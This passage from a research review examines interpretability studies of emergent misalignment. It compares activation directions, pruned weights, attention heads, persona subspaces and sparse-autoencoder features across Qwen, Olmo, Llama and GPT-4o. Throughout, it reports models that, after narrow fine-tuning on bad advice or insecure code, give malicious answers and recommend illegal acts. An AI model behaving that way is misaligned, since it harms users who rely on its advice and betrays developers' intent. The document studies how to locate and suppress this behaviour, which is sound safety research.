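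The agreement appeared only in late layers and at one learning rate, 0.0001. At 0.001, it collapsed because the step was too large for the linear approximation. The researchers also built steering vectors from random weight changes that happened to improve a task. These vectors beat random directions in 9 of 14 combinations of model and task, so the link often holds outside the cleanest case, but not always.

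The formula makes such agreement less surprising. A gradient step that makes right answers more likely must do so by changing activations, and the steering vector comes from activations that distinguish true statements from false ones. The two methods measure the same causal chain at different points. The formula also holds whether the step changes one weight or all of them, so the agreement is little evidence that a few weights are responsible.

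This result is still some evidence about directions, because the formula does not require the shift to be the same for every input. If one input's activations shifted by (3, 4) and another's by (−3, −4), the average would be zero, and there would be no useful steering vector to find. Here the cosine was 0.58, so the shifts had a common part that resembled the difference between true and false statements.

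### Emergent misalignment as a test case

Emergent misalignment is the best test of the argument from convergence, because researchers have studied it through both weights and activations, often in the same models. Betley and colleagues discovered it by accident in 2025, when models they had fine-tuned to write insecure code began giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. The effect largely disappeared when the training data presented the same code as material for a security course.

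In 2025, Soligo, Turner and colleagues fine-tuned copies of one Qwen model on different narrow data sets and computed a misalignment direction from each copy's activations. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, reports that the cosines between these directions were above 0.8 in all but four layers. When Soligo and colleagues removed one such direction at every layer, the rate of misaligned answers fell from 17% to 0.25%. Removing it at layer 24 alone reduced the rate to 4%. Removing the same direction from models trained on other data reduced their misalignment by 90% and 78%.

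In a companion study, Turner and colleagues looked for the smallest change that would cause emergent misalignment, and reduced the fine-tuning to a rank-one adapter on a single weight matrix. A small, low-rank change could also install the habits that Bozoukov and colleagues studied.

A group at OpenAI approached the problem without fixing on one direction beforehand. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice and on insecure code, then compared the models before and after:

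1. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on the activations of GPT-4o's middle layer.
2. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on prompts that elicit misaligned answers, and kept the 1,000 features whose activity had increased most.
3. They steered the original model with each of these features, and kept the ten that caused the most misalignment without making the model incoherent.
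4. They subtracted these ten from the misaligned models to check that the misalignment fell.

The strongest feature, which the researchers called the "toxic persona" feature, was active on quotations from morally questionable characters. In their main comparison, the change in its activity distinguished every misaligned model from the aligned ones, although its activity also rose in some other models that showed no misalignment in tests. Several of the other nine features concerned sarcasm or satire. Different training data activated different sets of these features, and the features produced different kinds of misbehaviour. For example, steering with the toxic persona feature led to more recommendations of illegal acts but not to more factual errors.

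Features that become less active also affect misalignment. In OpenAI's December 2025 follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, Dupré la Tour examined the features whose activity had fallen most. One was associated with the model's usual assistant character, and restoring it by steering brought misalignment below 1% in all the misaligned models. However, subtracting features of this kind from the original model often caused little misalignment, so their absence alone does not explain the behaviour.

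Studies of weights also found that different data sets can produce similar changes. Fierro and Roger's weight difference for an "evil" trait pointed in a similar direction to the weight changes that cause emergent misalignment. Nadaf cites a 2025 study by Arturi and colleagues, which found that different narrow tasks change overlapping low-rank subspaces of the weights.

Orgad and colleagues used their pruning method to select individual weights, based on a fine-tuned model's answers on one narrow subject. They deleted those weights from the original model before fine-tuning it. This reduced emergent misalignment in all three models they tested, for each of three subjects (medicine, extreme sports and finance). Weights chosen using one subject usually also reduced the misalignment caused by training on another when they were deleted. Deleting random weights of similar size did not help, and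 deleting the weights for harmful responses helped only occasionally.

The pruned models still learned to give bad advice on the subject they were trained on. A judge model scored this narrow behaviour from 0 to 10, and pruned and unpruned models scored about equally high after fine-tuning. The deleted weights therefore seem to matter for how the behaviour spreads to other subjects. Pruning usually had small side effects, but deleting the weights chosen for extreme sports made the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model noticeably worse at coding.

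Attention heads show a similar pattern. After their replacement experiment, Haseeb and Tahir took the three heads that ranked highly in every model and replaced their outputs in one misaligned model with those from another. They then measured how strongly the model preferred a set of misaligned answers to aligned ones. On average, the transplanted outputs had between 59% and 119% of the effect of the model's own outputs.

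Across the medical, sports and financial data, the results for directions, weights and heads all transfer at least partly from one subject to another. This is better evidence of a common mechanism than any single study provides. But these are still different claims about where a behaviour is located, and one that depends on a few weights need not be confined to a few layers. The few weights behind harmful responses, for example, are spread widely through the network.

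To connect the results for emergent misalignment, a researcher could delete the weights that Orgad and colleagues identified, fine-tune the model, and check whether its activations still shifted along the direction that Soligo and colleagues found. If the shift disappeared along with the misalignment, the weights would probably help to produce the shift. If the shift remained, the weights would probably act after it or by another route.

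### What a model reads and what training writes

Soligo and colleagues compared a direction in activations with a change in weights. The cosine between their misalignment direction and the direction a rank-one adapter adds to the residual stream was 0.04, so the two were nearly perpendicular. Removing the misalignment direction from the adapter's update reduced misalignment only from 17% to 13%, whereas removing it from the activations at every layer had almost eliminated misalignment.

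Later layers can explain the difference. Suppose the residual stream has three entries and an adapter in an early layer adds (2, 0, 0). A later layer reads the first entry and adds the same amount to the third, so the total change is (2, 0, 2). If only the third entry affects the answer, the direction that matters is (0, 0, 1). Projecting this direction out of the activations after the later layer stops the behaviour, but removing it from the adapter's update has no effect because the update has no component in that direction.

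Something like this seems to happen in the real model. The activation shifts caused by the adapter became more like the misalignment direction in later layers, reaching a cosine similarity of 0.42 by layer 40. Soligo and colleagues concluded that the adapter depends on the misalignment direction later in the network to cause misalignment. The adapter and the direction are therefore probably parts of one process, but researchers could not easily have inferred one from the other.

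Nadaf describes this as a difference between what a model reads and what training writes. The model reads a direction if later layers use the activations along it. Training writes by changing the weights, and those changes may point elsewhere. Nadaf tested the distinction in July 2026 on a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, looking for the directions before any fine-tuning:

1. Take a response and put it after a system prompt that describes the speaker as dangerously reckless.
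2. Put exactly the same response after a prompt that describes the speaker as cautious.
3. Subtract the two sets of activations. The response is identical, so the difference should reflect who the model has been told is speaking.
4. Repeat this in four subject areas, and find the four main directions of the differences in each.

The persona subspaces for the four subjects overlapped by 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.0008 for random subspaces. Subspaces for writing style overlapped more, at 0.80, so high overlap is not specific to character. But the part shared by the four persona subspaces lay mostly outside the part shared by the style subspaces.

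Nadaf then intervened on the persona subspace in three ways:

| Intervention | Misaligned answers | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Project it out of the activations throughout fine-tuning | 0.0% | 27.5% with a random subspace |
| Project it out of the weight gradient during fine-tuning | 26.6% | 26.7% with no projection |
| Add it to the activations of the original model | Up to 45.4% | No misalignment with a random vector |

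Without any intervention, the first fine-tuning procedure gave a rate of 27.7%. Keeping the subspace out of the activations therefore prevented misalignment completely, while preventing the weights from changing along it made no difference. The toy example explains how this is possible, since training that cannot write along one direction can write along another that later layers convert into the first.

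The contrast in the table is less clear than it looks. The first experiment trained seven types of weight matrix and the second only two, so where Nadaf applied the projection is not the only difference between them. The random subspace had a matching number of dimensions but probably contained much less of the model's activation, and removing a subspace the model barely uses would do little harm. Nadaf did not run a control that removed an equal amount of activation.

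There is also some doubt about what Nadaf's projection removed. Fine-tuned models normally gave bad advice on their training subject in 90% of cases, but never did so with the subspace projected out. The projection may have stopped the model from representing a reckless adviser at all. Orgad and colleagues' pruned models, however, learned the narrow behaviour normally. This comparison does not settle the question, because the two studies measured narrow behaviour differently and Nadaf's measure uses the same alignment scores as the main result.

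The projection was also much less effective after fine-tuning. When Nadaf removed the subspace only while a fine-tuned model was answering, misalignment fell by 36%. Removing Soligo and colleagues' single direction eliminated nearly all of it. Nadaf intervened at three layers and Soligo and colleagues at every layer, which may account for some of the gap. But Soligo and colleagues computed their direction from models that were already misaligned, while Nadaf found the persona subspace in the original model, so the direction and the subspace may overlap without being the same.

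Editing the finished weights worked no better. Nadaf removed the persona subspace from the weight matrices that write to the residual stream, but activations had to be pushed just as strongly as before the edit to bring misalignment back. When Nadaf extracted the subspace again from the edited model, about 97% of it lay within the space the edit was meant to clear.

Nadaf had more success with a set of weight directions built from models that had already become misaligned. Preventing training from changing the weights along these directions reduced the model's preference for misaligned answers 3.6 times as much as applying the same restriction to random directions. It also made the model much less able to depict a bad character on request. Nadaf treats these weight directions and the persona subspace as aspects of the same structure, but did not measure their overlap.

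For the second premise, this means that a behaviour can be localised in both weights and activations, but in different places. Intervening on a direction in activations may be a good way to stop a behaviour even if that direction is a poor guide to which weights to edit.

### A direction that depends on the training data

Soligo and colleagues' directions may instead be similar because all their training data consisted of people asking for advice. Schupbach's test would require data in another form. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) used such data in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, comparing models trained on advice with models trained on insecure code and on advice rewritten as code. For example, they turned a question about whether a new exercise routine affects blood donation into a request to write a function containing the same bad advice.

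| Pair of training sets | Original model | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Medical and financial advice | Olmo | 0.77 |
| Medical advice and insecure code | Olmo | −0.04 |
| Financial advice and insecure code | Olmo | 0.18 |
| Medical advice and odd aesthetic preferences | Qwen | 0.80 |
| Medical advice and the same advice as code | Qwen | 0.46 |
| Medical advice and aesthetic preferences as code | Qwen | −0.12 |

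The directions were similar when the data had a similar form and could be unrelated when the form differed. Rewriting medical advice as code without changing its content reduced the cosine similarity to 0.46, so part of the original similarity must have come from the form of the data. Changing the form also reduced misalignment by about half on average across the data sets and models.

Li and colleagues then tested whether a misalignment direction found in one model would work in another. An Olmo model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing its own misalignment direction lowered the rate to 1.30%, but removing the direction found in the model trained on insecure code raised it to 15.28%. A direction that reduces misalignment in one model can therefore increase it in another, even when both come from the same original model.

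They also found that misalignment is strongest on prompts close to the training data. The distance between the prompts and the training data, measured in the model's activations before harmful fine-tuning, had an average correlation of −0.73 with later misalignment across 12 combinations of model and data. They argue that distance should matter much less if fine-tuning simply switched on an evil character. When they asked the original models to act evil, there was almost no correlation on average, but the results varied widely. In Olmo, the correlation was −0.66 for the prompted character and −0.65 for the fine-tuned model, so this comparison does not rule out an evil character in that model.

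These results contradict Nadaf's less directly than they may seem to. Nadaf found that, in the original model, the persona subspace for coding prompts overlapped with those for the other subjects. A model could have a shared representation of reckless speakers that training on insecure code hardly uses. Nadaf accepts that the causal results may not extend to insecure code in a model of this size. Wang and colleagues' results are also consistent with this explanation, since in GPT-4o insecure code produced the most unusual pattern of features and misbehaviour.

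The method of fine-tuning can matter as much as the data. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) found that training low-rank adapters on insecure code caused broad misalignment in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, while full fine-tuning on the same data did not. The shift in activations had a cosine of 0.17 with the persona direction for a rank-one adapter and −0.10 for full fine-tuning. Low-rank training may therefore favour a solution that uses the persona direction. If so, studies that rely on low-rank training would tend to find that solution.

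Drake and Eberstadt also provide some independent support for Nadaf. When they projected a persona direction out of the activations during low-rank training, misalignment fell from 4.75% to 1.6%, and the model still learned to write insecure code. Projecting out a random direction reduced misalignment only to 4.4%. In another experiment, however, they pushed the activations away from the persona direction during full fine-tuning, and misalignment rose from about 24% to 51%. They suggest that training overcompensated for the push. They ran this experiment only once per condition, on a smaller model and different data.

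### What the studies have in common

Many of the experiments share models and data:

| Work | Original models | Narrow training data |
|---|---|---|
| Soligo and colleagues | Qwen2.5 14B | Medicine, sports, finance |
| Nadaf | Qwen2.5 14B | Medicine, sports, finance, some code |
| Haseeb and Tahir | Qwen2.5 3B | Medicine, sports, finance |
| Orgad and colleagues | Qwen2.5 14B and 32B, Llama 3.1 8B | Medicine, sports, finance |
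| Wang and colleagues | GPT-4o | Bad advice in eight subjects, insecure code |
| Li and colleagues, for the comparison of directions | Qwen2.5 32B, Olmo 3.1 32B | Medicine, finance, aesthetic preferences, code |

Another result from the same Qwen model and the same three data sets shows that the finding is repeatable, but the finding could still depend on Qwen or on the form of the advice. The results from Llama and GPT-4o are more informative because they show that Qwen models are not the only ones that behave this way. The GPT-4o results also came from different advice, written for the purpose. However, they support a version of the claim with at least ten relevant features, so they are weaker evidence for a single direction.

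Low-rank fine-tuning is a second common factor, since Soligo and colleagues, Nadaf, and Haseeb and Tahir all used adapters. An adapter allows only low-rank changes, so any low-dimensional structure found afterwards is partly a result of the training method. Nadaf's subspace is an exception because it came from a model before fine-tuning.

Most of the methods also start by comparing examples with the behaviour to examples without it. If the two sets differ in some other way, a direction, a weight difference and a list of important weights could all reflect that difference. In Haseeb and Tahir's study, the medical model wrote both the aligned and the misaligned answers used to find directions in all three models, so some of the overlap between the top-ranked heads could reflect that model's writing style. Their replacement experiment is less exposed to this problem, because each model wrote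 its own answers during the test.

Differences in response length, for example, can mislead. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, repeatedly trained a model to be misaligned and then aligned again. According to Nadaf, a realigned model at first seemed to resist becoming misaligned a second time, but the resistance disappeared when Rao and colleagues matched the lengths of the safe and risky answers. Turner and colleagues had linked a sudden change in an adapter's direction during training to the start of misalignment, but Rao and colleagues also measured how the direction changed and found no such relationship with misalignment scores.

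The language models used as judges are another shared source of error. They decided which answers counted as misaligned in nearly all this work, often on questions from Betley and colleagues' original set. Li and colleagues found a correlation of 0.60 between their judge's ratings and human ratings of 200 answers. That is good enough to detect large effects, but a judge that labelled blunt answers as malicious would do so for both steered and pruned models.

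The third premise is therefore only partly true. Different groups have separately ruled out the explanation that any disturbance would have the same effect, by intervening with random directions, heads and weights. The explanations that depend on advice data or low-rank training remain more plausible, since changing either the data or the training method can change the result. In terms of the earlier example, agreement among the Qwen studies on the three advice data sets is more likely to have a ratio near 1.2 than near 3.

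### Whether the tested behaviours are typical

Emergent misalignment may also be unusually easy to locate, for several reasons that Wang and colleagues give. They already knew what behaviour they were looking for, a judge model could easily recognise it, and a set of prompts reliably produced it. The fine-tuning was also brief and narrow, so the misalignment was probably one of the largest changes inside the model. A developer looking for a slight bias after months of varied training would have none of these advantages.

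It is not a typical result of narrow harmful training. Nadaf cites a 2026 study by Schreiber and Goldstein that tried to reproduce it in 12 open models and found it consistently in only two, both among the largest. Researchers studying its mechanism naturally choose models in which it is strong, and a common direction may also be easiest to find in those models.

The range of behaviours studied is also small. Most of the work on weights and activations concerns refusal, harmful responses, flattery, evil characters and a few habits that researchers installed on purpose. People can describe each of these in a sentence and write examples with and without it, as contrastive methods require. Developers have also trained models against several of them, and Orgad and colleagues suspect that this training makes harmful responses easier to separate. The findings may not generalise, since the same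 pruning method could not isolate factual knowledge from the model's other abilities.

Wang and colleagues made one attempt to search without relying on a known behaviour. They repeated the first stage using only the fine-tuning data, without the prompts that had revealed the misalignment. The toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still among the 100, out of 2.1 million, whose activity had increased most. An investigator who read descriptions of those 100 might have become suspicious. But the researchers did not know how well the next stage, finding which features affect the model's behaviour, would work without prompts that show the behaviour.
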